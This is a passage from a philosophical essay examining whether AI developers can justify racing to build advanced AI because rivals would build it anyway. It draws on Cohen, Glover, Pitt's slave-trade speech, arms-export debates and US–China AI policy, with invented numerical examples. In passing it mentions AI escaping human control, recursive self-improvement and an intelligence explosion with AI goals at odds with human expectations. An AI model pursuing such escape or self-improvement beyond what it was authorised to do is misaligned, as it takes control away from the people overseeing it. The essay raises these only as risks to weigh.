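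A strict consequentialist will reject Cohen's claim. He can say that the kidnappers as a group should let the child go, but a dispensable member has no duty to quit because quitting would achieve nothing. This is consistent, but it lets every member give the same excuse. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes this as a failure by consequentialism's own standards, because the acts together have a bad result and yet consequentialism seems unable to condemn any of them.

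### Clean hands

A builder can reply that worrying about his own part in the result is rather self-centred. If the outcome is fixed, refusing protects nobody and only keeps his hands clean. Glover makes this criticism of a principle he takes from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, roughly that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. When refusing makes the outcome worse, other people suffer so that the refuser can keep his hands clean.

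Glover suspects we are drawn to Solzhenitsyn's principle because we admire the people who live by it. But we can admire a man's character and still think he made the wrong choice. If Jim couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would see a fine trait that influenced him too strongly. He would think much less of a Jim who explained that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and meant to keep his integrity rather than save nineteen lives.

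The charge of self-indulgence depends on the refusal making other people worse off. In the strict no-difference version of the argument, it doesn't, because the same system arrives on the same day whoever builds it. The charge has force only when someone worse takes the refuser's place, so a builder who makes it has switched to the better-hands version.

*What Job You Can Accept*, an engineering-ethics exercise from the Online Ethics Center, shows how naturally people make this argument. Gerald's friends urge him to apply for a job with a pesticide company. Allen says the work will get done anyway. Bob adds that a true believer in the job would be worse, and that an unenthusiastic Gerald might slow things down a little. Don suggests that Gerald might even introduce a few reforms from the inside.

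Researchers who worry about AI could get the same advice, and how good it is depends on the job. A researcher whose task is to make models more capable can slow the project only by doing her work badly, so Glover's point about daily deception applies to her. She may also lose the influence she joined to gain, since companies tend to listen to people who get results. A researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour in the models can do her job well and make the project safer. If the company would otherwise have given her post to someone careless, she can use the better-hands argument to justify her own work, but not everything the company does.

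MacIntosh, in *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, defends the weapons industry in nearly the opposite way, arguing that it can be good to leave some tasks to people without scruples. In his parable, a sniper has wounded a soldier and shoots each comrade who tries to rescue him. The platoon could escape but won't abandon the wounded man, until a psychopath in their ranks kills him so that they will all leave. The survivors owe the psychopath their lives, but they aren't guilty of the killing. On this view, George should perhaps be glad that someone else can take the job. But the psychopath only had to fire one shot, which he could do as well as anyone. In dangerous research, a person's scruples may affect how safely he works, which is why the older chemist was alarmed.

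### The same excuse for selling arms

Politicians have long used this excuse to defend arms exports. In July 2002 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that if Britain closed down its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, reports a similar argument from Philip Hammond, a later foreign secretary. The Trump administration made the argument too in 2019, when American lawmakers voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

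One response is to deny that someone else would build it. In Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth* (2023), researchers from the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, write that the argument exaggerates the risks of refusing to sell. The argument is surely more plausible for some weapons than for others. A government that can't buy rifles from one country can soon buy them from another, but an air force that flies American jets needs American parts and training, and would take years to switch. Advanced AI is more like the jets, because only a few companies can build it.

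Another response accepts that someone else would have acted anyway. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen considers the excuse that selling arms to an oppressive regime leaves its victims no worse off than they would otherwise have been, which he calls the "inconsequence argument". He replies that the sale may harm the victims both materially, through the weapons, and through what it expresses, for instance that the seller doesn't care what happens to them. Another seller might have caused the same material harm, but Christensen describes expressed harms as additive. If Britain sells the weapons, the victims suffer a harm from Britain that differs from the one a French sale would have caused. Expressed harm seems less important for AI, because a company that builds a risky system isn't siding with an oppressor against particular victims, even if it shows some disregard for the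 people it endangers.

Consequentialists normally compare an act with its alternatives, which is why the excuse is a problem for them. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*, which quotes Blair's remark, mistakenly says that even consequentialists can't accept the excuse, on the grounds that they think an act with bad consequences is simply wrong. The article has a better argument in its example of three young men who come across an old man on his own. One of them is determined that somebody will rob him. If one of the other two does it instead, hardly anyone would think him blameless. A consequentialist could say that we are judging the robber's character, as Glover suggests we often do, since he wanted the money and wasn't trying to spare the old man anything. But many people who offer the excuse, including arms exporters and AI companies, also have something to gain.

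In all of these cases, the replacement is assumed to be certain, but in practice it rarely is. Kagan's own solution relies on this uncertainty. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers have no effect on how many he orders, but one in every 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know which one she is should therefore expect to add one chicken on average. Likewise, a company that is 90 percent sure that others would build the same system should expect a 10 percent chance of preventing it by abstaining. If the system might kill a great many people, even a tenth of that harm is large.

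### How replaceable are AI builders?

When a researcher turns down a job at an AI company, the company hires the next-best applicant and loses only the difference in skill between the two. But that applicant has usually left another job in the field, so another employer now has a vacancy. Each hire from within the field opens another vacancy, until a post stays empty or someone from outside fills it. A researcher who moves between AI companies therefore takes nothing from the field as a whole, while one who leaves the field for good takes away roughly one researcher's work, less whatever a newcomer can do in her place.

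Suppose a company has 1,000 equally good researchers and is 1,000 days from finishing. Without one of them, it would finish about a day later. If a replacement did 90 percent as much work, the delay would be about a tenth of a day, or 2.4 hours.

Glover warns that the scale of a problem can make a worthwhile contribution look trivial. Suppose that an extra year of safety research would lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that year would save 80 million lives on average, and an extra tenth of a day would save about 22,000. These figures are invented, and they assume that the company is in the lead, so that delaying it delays advanced AI everywhere. The same arithmetic can also count against her, because if advanced AI would soon cure common diseases, people will die during the delay. In neither case does it support the claim that her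 choice makes no difference.

Researchers also differ in ability, and a company that offers one of them millions of dollars a year evidently doesn't believe the next applicant would do as well. Sometimes a small group pursues an idea that most of its colleagues doubt, and the idea turns out to matter a great deal. Someone else might have had it a month later, or might not have had it for years. The people in such groups are the hardest to replace, so they have the weakest claim to the excuse.

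For a whole company, the answer depends on how far ahead of the others it is. Suppose four companies are building the same dangerous system, and A would finish in June 2028, B in September 2028, C in December 2028 and D in December 2029. Assume for now that if some stop, the others keep to their dates.

| Who stops | When the world first gets the system | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | June 2028 | None |
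| Only B, or only C | June 2028 | None |
| Only A | September 2028 | 3 months |
| A and B | December 2028 | 6 months |
| A, B and C | December 2029 | 18 months |

B and C can each correctly say that stopping alone would delay nothing. A can say that stopping alone would delay powerful AI by only three months, which is roughly what Amodei meant when he wrote that others would build it "nearly as fast". But if all three stopped, the delay would be eighteen months, and the delays each could cause alone add up to only three. The other fifteen months depend on what the companies do together. Glover's principle can't divide those months among the companies, because the date on which somebody finishes first is a sharp line, like the line between winning and losing an election. Parfit and Cohen can still say that B and C belong to a group that is depriving everyone of that time.

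The table is probably wrong about what would happen if A stopped. A's researchers, investors and chips wouldn't disappear, and if most of them went to B, B might finish before September. But B might also finish later, since it may have been aiming for September mainly because A was aiming for June. And if the leading company gave up an enormous business because it thought the product too dangerous, its decision would attract far more attention than George's refusal. Glover makes a similar exception for Bertrand Russell, whose opposition could have a great effect because so many people took notice of him.

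## Do racers help make it true that their rivals will race?

A racer's minor premise, unlike a kidnapper's, is about what other people will do. If Cohen's objection applied only to speakers who describe their own conduct, it would never apply to a racer.

Cohen's wording is broader, though. A speaker has to answer for a premise if he "makes, or helps to make" it true, and people can help to make their predictions about others come true. If a man insults his neighbour every morning and then warns the other residents of the street that the neighbour is going to hit somebody, they may reasonably ask what he has done to make that true, even though his prediction is about the neighbour.

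The racer seems to have a way out that this man lacks, because the strict minor premise is that rivals will build *whatever we do*. The premise can be true only if our conduct doesn't affect them, and in that case we did nothing to make it true. If our conduct does affect them, the premise is false, and the race argument fails for that reason alone. So it seems that nobody could both make the strict premise true and rely on it.

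People rarely state the "others will build it anyway" argument in its strict form. They say that China won't slow down, or that somebody is going to build it. These remarks can mean "they will race", "we in this industry will race" or "they will race because we do", and how much the speaker helps make the claim true depends on which is meant.

### "They will race"

In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson describes an argument he often hears when he talks to people about AI safety. According to this argument, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does. China won't slow down, so America can't either.

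If Beijing would pursue AGI even if America had no AI companies, an American who says "China won't slow down" is an observer, no more responsible for that fact than a weather forecaster is for rain. It would be pointless to ask him what justifies it. We can only ask how he knows, and he may not have a good answer. Many very intelligent people around the AI industry have told Thompson that they weren't China experts and then defended American strategy by appealing to what China would do.

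*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several scientists on the Manhattan Project came to believe they had rushed largely because of inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. It also cites evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress in AI.

The Manhattan Project also shows how an observer can turn into a participant. The Americans started it because they feared a German bomb. But the project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap*, so the Americans' race against Germany also helped to equip a second rival.

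Even a correct forecast that China will race leaves open whether it would do so if America held back.

It is also odd to treat a rival's behavior as a fixed fact when one could talk to the rival. Cohen imagines a poor person telling a group of rich people, in an objective tone, that they will work less if the top tax rises. Some of them protest that they would at least like to try to keep working as much. He replies that they are unlikely to stick to it, and asks them to vote against the rise. Cohen thinks this man is rejecting community with his listeners, or denying that they can choose what to do, or both. The man's prediction may still be right, but he has accepted it without giving them a chance to prove him wrong.

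### "We in this industry will race"

The British academics who said "Academics will go abroad" were also making a prediction, and it may have been accurate. But many of them were themselves thinking of leaving, so in Cohen's phrase about the rich, "a declaration of intention masquerades as a description of something beyond choice."

The AI industry makes a similar argument when it warns that strict regulation will drive AI development overseas. An economist who says this is making a forecast, but the head of a company that would move is partly describing a plan. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the warning in the first person, saying that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. Within days he said that the company had no plans to leave. If he had said only that AI companies would leave Europe, nobody could have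 asked him to change his mind, because he wouldn't have said what he was going to do.

Whether the minor premise covers a racer's own conduct depends on the decision under discussion. If Anthropic is deciding whether to build, the "others" are OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, whose actions are outside Anthropic's control in the sense that it doesn't run them. But suppose a legislature is deciding whether to restrict the whole industry, and someone from Anthropic testifies that AI companies will find a way to build regardless. The premise then includes Anthropic, and a senator could fairly ask whether Anthropic itself would do so.

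The same witness could therefore be an observer at his morning board meeting and a participant when he testifies that afternoon. The phrase "others will build it anyway" makes it easy to switch between these roles without noticing.

Cohen thinks that a rich person easily talks about his class like a sociologist because his own choice is only one of millions of similar ones. The heads of the leading AI companies have less excuse. Only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, so when one of their chief executives remarks that the industry is moving very fast, he is largely describing decisions that he approved. Cohen imagines a kidnapper who tells the parents that he is sorry, but the fact is that he won't release their child unless they pay. Such a man would have to be either making a grim joke or crazy. A chief executive who says he is sorry that superintelligence is inevitable,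 in the same month that he orders the chips to build it, isn't crazy, because other people really are building it too, but his description leaves out his own part.

No single company can make "the industry will build" false, so each company is at most part of the reason it is true. Being only part of the reason doesn't excuse a company, just as it doesn't excuse a member of the band of kidnappers.

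### "They will race because we do"

Nobody defends racing by saying "they will race because we do", since that implies that they might stop if we did. But when people say only "they will race", their own racing may in some cases be the real reason their rivals will race. A racer in that position would resemble the man who provokes his neighbour.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an opponent is substantially less likely to race if we refrain. If we race, they argue, the opponent may decide that it must race too to avoid domination, and it becomes more likely to conclude, wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible. They are more confident that racing changes how an opponent sees its incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves, but they still warn that the case for racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

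Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the racers' own assumptions. They argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, building it in a hurry risks war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home. They conclude that well-informed states would prefer that everyone show restraint, and would race only if they believed that others would. If this is right, the belief that rivals will race is one of the causes of racing, and people who spread it, sincerely or not, help make it true.

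Racers have given their rivals reasons to race. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch to investors, that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." That prediction gives investors a reason to buy shares, but it also gives managers at Google or Alibaba a reason to spend as much as possible before it is too late to catch up. In a 2024 essay, Amodei urged a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman think that statements like this give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

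### Affirming a value while offending it

Cohen argues that rich people are incoherent when they profess concern for the worst off and then work less because taxes go up. He compares them to people who complain about the city's street-cleaning while tossing their hamburger boxes into the gutter. The street may well be dirty and the cleaners slow, but people who minded litter that much wouldn't drop it.

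A racer can sound like this crowd when he says that nobody should be racing to build something so dangerous, but that others are, so his own company must hurry. The rich can be charged with incoherence because the minor premise of their argument is about them. The race argument's minor premise is about rivals, so the charge applies to a racer only to the extent that the premise also involves his own conduct, either because he belongs to the industry he describes or because his racing leads others to race.

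It also holds better against some versions of the race argument than others. Someone who uses the better-hands version appeals to what is best for the world, so he ought to mind if his own racing draws in less careful builders. Someone who uses the no-difference version need only claim that he doesn't want to make things worse. And a state that builds weapons to protect itself, and so frightens its neighbour into building them too, may be foolish, but it isn't insincere, because it does want to be safe.

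Even someone who uses the better-hands version may have a good reply. A woman who drives to work can sincerely complain about the traffic if there is no bus, and her complaint is more convincing if she is campaigning for one. Amodei and Pachocki gave some evidence that they would like the minor premise to be false when they signed the July statement, which asked for a way to slow everyone down together. A company that signed such a statement and then lobbied against the rules the statement called for would be helping to make the premise true.

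### How much influence would matter?

A racer could have some influence over its rivals but not enough to make restraint worthwhile. An example with invented numbers shows how much influence would be enough.

Suppose we have one rival, who is less careful than we are. The risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if only the rival builds, 10 percent if only we do, and 15 percent if both do, since either might finish first. If nobody builds, there is no risk. We are 95 percent sure the rival will build if we race. Racing therefore carries a risk of 0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 10, which is 14.75 percent.

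If we refrain, the risk is 20 percent multiplied by the chance that the rival builds without us.

| What we do | Chance that the rival builds | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 95% | 14.75% |
| Refrain | 95% | 19% |
| Refrain | 80% | 16% |
| Refrain | about 74% | 14.75% |
| Refrain | 60% | 12% |

If the rival is 95 percent likely to build whether or not we do, racing is safer, with a risk of 14.75 percent compared with 19 percent for refraining. If our restraint would lower that likelihood to 60 percent, refraining is safer, with a risk of 12 percent. The two choices are equally risky when the rival's likelihood of building if we refrain is about 74 percent (14.75 ÷ 20). So refraining is safer only if it would lower the chance that the rival builds by more than about 21 percentage points.

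We can roughly measure how much our racing helps make it true that the rival will build by subtracting the chance that it builds if we don't race from the chance that it builds if we do. If both chances are 95 percent, our racing makes no difference. If the chance is 95 percent when we race and 60 percent when we don't, our racing accounts for 35 of the 95 percentage points.

In the 80 percent row, racing is still the safer choice, although we account for 15 points of the rival's likelihood of building. We could truthfully say, "Our rival will probably build even if we stop, so it's safer for us to build too," while being part of the reason the rival is so likely to build. A racer can therefore rely on a premise and help to make it true, if he replaces the strict "whatever we do" with "probably, even if we stop". His position then resembles that of the manager who correctly tells the poor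 that they will do better if her taxes stay low.

The decision depends on how likely a rival is to build if we don't race, but racers usually cite evidence of how likely it is to build if we do. The rival's new data centres, models and recruits all appeared while we were racing, so they support the 95 percent in the first row. They would look the same whether the rival's chance of building without us was 95 or 60 percent.

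Katzke and Futerman give an example with a much lower threshold. The United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 percent. If it holds back, it thinks China is 20 percent likely to build superintelligence, and it considers any outcome of that as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, since 10 percent is the lower risk. For restraint to be the safer choice, it would have to cut the chance that China builds from 20 percent to below 10. The threshold is so low because the example treats a Chinese success as a catastrophe in itself, while in the first example the rival's success leads to catastrophe only one time in five. People who fear domination by China as much as extinction therefore need much better evidence that American restraint would influence China before they will favour it.

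The first example also favors racing in another way. It sets the risk if both sides build at 15 percent, midway between the risks of the careful builder and the careless one, as though competing made neither of them less careful. Suppose instead that each takes less care in order to beat the other, and the risk when both build is 25 percent. Racing then carries a risk of 0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × 10, or 24.25 percent. Refraining carries at most 20 percent, even if the rival is certain to build. Refraining is therefore safer whatever the rival does, so it no longer matters whether racing influences the rival. The same is true whenever the risk with two builders is above about 20.5 percent.

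In that case, a racer who proved the strict minor premise would still not have shown that racing is safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing does raise the risk, partly because each generation of models is replaced sooner, which leaves researchers less time to learn from it.

### Companies that created their own competitors

Racers' influence on one another is easiest to see inside the United States. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that if this was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. (The email became public when Musk sued OpenAI.) They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group who had left OpenAI, partly over safety concerns, founded Anthropic. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023.

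Each of these founders could truthfully say that others were already building AI, and each new company gave the next founder another example to point to. Some of them would probably have worked on AI anyway, perhaps at Google, but they would not have been competing with Google.

Product releases have also led rivals to race. Google had capable chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but was slower to offer them to the public and hurried to do so afterwards. When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, took credit for making Google race. He told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

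Companies' spending on AI may also be partly a response to what their rivals spend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this spending as an implicit forecast that very powerful AI is coming, since companies are staking their own money on it. But the paper adds that a firm may spend without independently reaching that conclusion, because falling behind a competitor that got there first would be catastrophic. If so, five enormous budgets are not five separate judgements that AGI is near, since one company may believe it while the other four fear that the first is right.

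### How followers use the leader's work

Racing can give rivals the means to build as well as a motive. The most important means is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions through the ordinary paid service and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers from scratch. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite it as one reason catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward.

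In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI was accusing a competitor, so its claim doesn't establish how much DeepSeek relied on American models. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention such accusations and think a leader could lose a substantial part of its lead through distillation, even if nobody stole the model itself.

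Racers can also help their rivals by developing technology that the rivals then steal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a determined operation by a powerful state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and could not reach four or five within a few months. A state that stole a finished model would avoid most of the work of making one. Katzke and Futerman note that an American project could defeat its own purpose this way, by supplying research to the rivals it was meant to beat.

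An American company that complains of Chinese copying weakens its own argument that China will build "nearly as fast". If the copying matters, China's speed depends partly on having something to copy.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that America reaches one level of capability in January 2027 and the next in January 2028. China follows six months behind, partly by copying. On its own, it would need two years for a step that takes America one.

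| | China reaches the first level | Somebody first reaches the next level |
|---|---|---|
| America carries on | July 2027 | January 2028 (America) |
| America stops at the first level | July 2027 | July 2029 (China) |

If America stops, China can still copy what already exists, so it reaches the first level on time. After that it has to go on alone, and the world gets the next level eighteen months later than it otherwise would. The delay would equal America's six-month lead only if China could reach the next level as fast alone as it does while following.

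### Rivals with their own reasons

China's interest in AI is only partly a reaction to American companies. Its government also wants AI for its factories, laboratories and armed forces, and so has reasons to develop it whether or not American companies do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in October 2018, four years before ChatGPT, that China must occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies." In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, while warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges".

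There are also many developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens in China. It is difficult to believe that all of them would give up because one American company had. Interest in AGI was widespread even before the present boom. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

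Chinese developers have also become more open about their aims. Thompson reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the established companies aiming for superintelligence. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) adds that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". These statements make it harder to argue that only Americans want to build such systems.

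They don't settle whether China is *racing* to build them. Rendall and colleagues think it doesn't yet appear to be, and find neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." Some of those actors probably believe it, and others may be exaggerating the threat because they would profit from the response. But Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. The Americans who told it would then have helped make it true.

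Some of the disagreement is about what China wants AI for. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thompson interviewed, says that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Beijing's main AI policy, "AI+", aims to add AI to fields like manufacturing and scientific research. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise says that Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, because of both constraints on their industry and official priorities. China is short of advanced chips and strong in robotics, and Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that its scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge through machines that interact with the physical world and are less inclined than Americans to expect a sudden explosion driven by software.

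jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another of Thompson's interviewees, thinks that Chinese firms are more serious about AGI and self-improvement than most people suppose. He also says that they regard themselves as "fast followers", who can build on American work on alignment and security. There is no conflict between ambition and following. A company may want AGI for reasons of its own and still depend on others for how soon it gets there. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*, described Chinese developers in June as trying to close the gap while Anthropic reported that its Mythos model was edging closer to self-improvement. Had there been no Mythos, they might have had the same goal, but they would have had no gap to close.

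Recent events offer slight evidence about what China would do if America held back. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Days later Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs, who reports both events, notes that the article doesn't call for a slowdown and may not signal a change of policy, and that China's own record of the meeting adds little. Still, a government whose leading journal publishes such a warning has at least one reason of its own for restraint, which should make an American less confident that China would build superintelligence even if America didn't.

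American companies have thus done more to make the minor premise true of one another than of China. They seem to have mainly affected how fast China moves, and perhaps whether its government comes to see AI as a race for dominance. They have had less influence on whether China wants advanced AI in the first place.

Racers may also have made the premise true in ways they can no longer undo. Cohen observes that the further back one traces the causes of people's present options, "the more one encounters open possibilities that were closed by human choice." An hour after setting a house on fire, an arsonist can truthfully say that it will burn whether he stays or leaves. Unlike the kidnapper, who can still let the child go, the arsonist can no longer change the fact he is reporting, but he did just as much to make it true.

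As of late 2026, American companies have shown that very capable AI is possible, roughly how to make it, and how much money it can bring in. If they all stopped tomorrow, their rivals would still know this. So it may now be true that rivals will build advanced AI whatever the American companies do next, partly because of what those companies have already done. A company that has been building AI for ten years can't justify that work by pointing out that it is too late to undo it.

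## Can rivals make the same argument in return?

On 2 April 1792 William Wilberforce asked the House of Commons to end the British slave trade, and the prime minister, William Pitt the Younger, spoke in support. Hardly anyone in the debate still defended the trade itself. Most of their opponents said they wanted abolition too, but later. One reason they gave was that Britain would achieve little by stopping if other countries carried on. Pitt imitated them declaring that nobody cared more for Africa, "but the French will not abolish,—the Dutch will not abolish."

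This is the no-difference version of the race argument, applied to the slave trade instead of AI. Pitt first challenged the premise that other countries would take over Britain's share of the trade. He said that anyone who continues to take part in an evil on the grounds that it is incurable should be extremely sure that it is. He doubted that France would take over Britain's share, because Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), the colony that used to buy three-quarters of France's slaves, was in the middle of a slave revolt. The Portuguese, Dutch and Spanish would need one and a half to two million pounds at once, and he didn't see where they would get it.

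Pitt then argued that France could use the same reasoning to wait for Britain, and with more justification, because no nation in Europe was as deeply involved in the slave trade as Britain. Parliament had studied the trade for years, and if it now voted to continue, a French minister could cite the vote as the best possible proof that the trade was just. Pitt warned the House that presuming other nations would continue would not shift Britain's guilt onto them. Britain would have to answer for their crimes as well as its own, since he had strong reasons to believe that whether they persisted "depends upon us".

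The Commons voted by 230 to 85 for gradual abolition instead, and Britain did not end its trade until 1807. Pitt was too hopeful about other countries. Denmark had just decided to end its trade by stages, but Portuguese and Spanish traders carried on for decades after Britain stopped, mainly to Brazil and Cuba. He had also said, though, that Britain should give up so criminal a trade even if others kept it. His reversal of the argument holds whether or not other countries stop. If Britain and France had each known for certain that the other would carry on, each could have used the other as an excuse, and both would have continued the trade.

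### The generals and the Lithuanians

Cohen uses a similar pair of arguments to explain justificatory community. He imagines Moscow's generals and the leaders of Lithuania's independence movement each urging the other to back down. He gave his lectures in May 1991, fourteen months after Lithuania declared independence from the Soviet Union and four months after Soviet troops killed more than a dozen people in Vilnius.

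| | The generals, to the Lithuanians | The Lithuanians, to the generals |
|---|---|---|
| Major premise | We should all avoid widespread bloodshed. | We should all avoid widespread bloodshed. |
| Minor premise | If you keep seeking independence, we will use force, and much blood will flow. | If you use force, we will keep seeking independence, and much blood will flow. |
| Conclusion | So you should stop seeking independence. | So you should drop your plan to use force. |

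Both minor premises can be true at once, and will be if neither side means to give way. The major premise favours neither side, since there would be no bloodshed if either gave way. To settle who ought to give way, they would have to discuss matters that neither argument mentions, such as whether Moscow has any right to hold Lithuania by force. Cohen says that if both sides feel they owe each other a justification, each will try to show that the other's minor premise *should* be false, whether or not it is true. If the generals dismiss that question, they are refusing justificatory community with the Lithuanians.

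Many people would expect the Lithuanians to do better in that exchange. So two arguments can mirror each other exactly even when one speaker is in the right. The mirroring shows only that we can't tell which one from the arguments as they stand.

The generals want their listeners to give way, whereas a racer wants permission to go ahead himself. He usually addresses his own legislature, investors or employees, and the rival only overhears. But suppose he told the rival directly, "You will build advanced AI whatever we do, so we may build it too." The rival could answer, "*You* will build it whatever *we* do, so we may build it." How much this answer weakens the racer's argument depends on which version of it he is using.

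### Turning each version round

Two racers can both use the no-difference version and both be right about the facts, just as each of Parfit's gunmen can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. But they can both be right only if each would build regardless of what the other did. In that case, each is building for its own reasons, perhaps profit or prestige, and cites its rival only as an excuse.

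The excuse also suits a follower better than a leader, which is why Pitt thought that France could use it with more justice than Britain. A Chinese developer several months behind the Americans can truthfully say that stopping alone would delay nothing, but the company in front can't. So when an American defends the leading company with the no-difference version, the same argument works better for the companies behind it.

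The self-protection version reverses just as easily, and both sides have made it in similar words. The American investor Marc Andreessen, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, wrote in 2023 that the greatest single risk of AI is that "China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. In 2026 Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports that he accused Washington of turning AI into a weapon and said that Beijing would keep strengthening its own position. Gao doesn't speak for the government. Taken literally, his principle would also rule out Chinese dominance, and an American could hold him to that.

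Americans and Chinese can both reasonably fear that the other country alone will have superintelligence, because they would then be at its mercy. Amodei has written hopefully of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand permanently. Many Americans remember 1991 as the year the Cold War ended well, but officials in Moscow and Beijing also remember it as the year a Communist superpower fell apart.

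However, two racers who both use this version can't both keep the strict minor premise. Someone who builds only to protect himself would stop if his rival did. If that is true of America, then China is wrong to say that America will build whatever China does, and the same holds with the countries reversed. When each side says "we would rather not, but you would do it regardless", each denies what the other says about itself. Both could retreat to the weaker claim that "you will probably build, even if we stop", which two frightened and sincere governments might believe of each other for years.

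Chinese officials, unlike Gao, mostly say there should be no race at all. In June, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Global Times' *‘AI should not be owned by major countries’* (2026). In September, Amodei called for slowing AI down in a way that would keep China from taking the lead. China rejected the idea that it was engaged in "malicious competition", BBC Mundo's *China rechaza la idea de que está en una “competencia maliciosa”* reported. The two governments held talks on AI later that month, during President Xi's visit to the United States. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, then urged both countries in an interview to "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026).

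An American may suspect that a country in second place talks about slowing down because it wants the leader to slow down. A Chinese official may suspect the same of an American who proposes a slowdown that would preserve America's lead. Either could be right, but a proposal isn't insincere just because it would help whoever makes it.

### Who is the safer builder?

The better-hands version is harder to defend when a rival makes the same argument, because two builders can't each be safer than the other, and if they are equally careless, both are wrong.

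AI companies have been making this claim against one another for a decade, and the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on it. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, helped found Safe Superintelligence. Its announcement, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence." The founders of all these companies may have been sincere, but people who have just started a company are not the best judges of whether it is more trustworthy than the one they left.

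Gao made a Chinese version of the claim, arguing that China's open-source models help prevent American domination of the technology. An American could reply that nobody can recall such a model once it is released, and that users can remove its safeguards. Both points are reasonable, and they concern different dangers. Open models make it harder for one government or company to hold all the power, but they also make it easier for criminals to gain some of it.

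To settle who is safer, people need evidence that the rival could examine, such as whether companies have kept their promises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI once had a team working on how to control superintelligence, and had committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to that work. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never honoured the commitment. A competitor can check a claim like that, and OpenAI can dispute it. Outside tests would provide even better evidence if the same testers put the same questions to every company's models.

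One racer may really be safer than another even if the rival never accepts it, just as a careful surgeon is safer than a quack who will never admit it. A racer with good private evidence may rightly be confident, but its rival may also have private evidence and be just as confident. If each can offer only its own good opinion of itself, both can make the same claim, and the public can't tell which is safer. The problem is worse between governments, because neither lets the other's inspectors into its laboratories.

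### "Would you stop if we did?"

A rival who hears "we are racing only because you are" would naturally ask whether the speaker would stop if the rival did. Two simple games show how much the answer matters. In both, America and China each choose whether to race or refrain, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is America's payoff and the second is China's. The numbers are invented, and higher ones are better.

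The first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | China refrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| America races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

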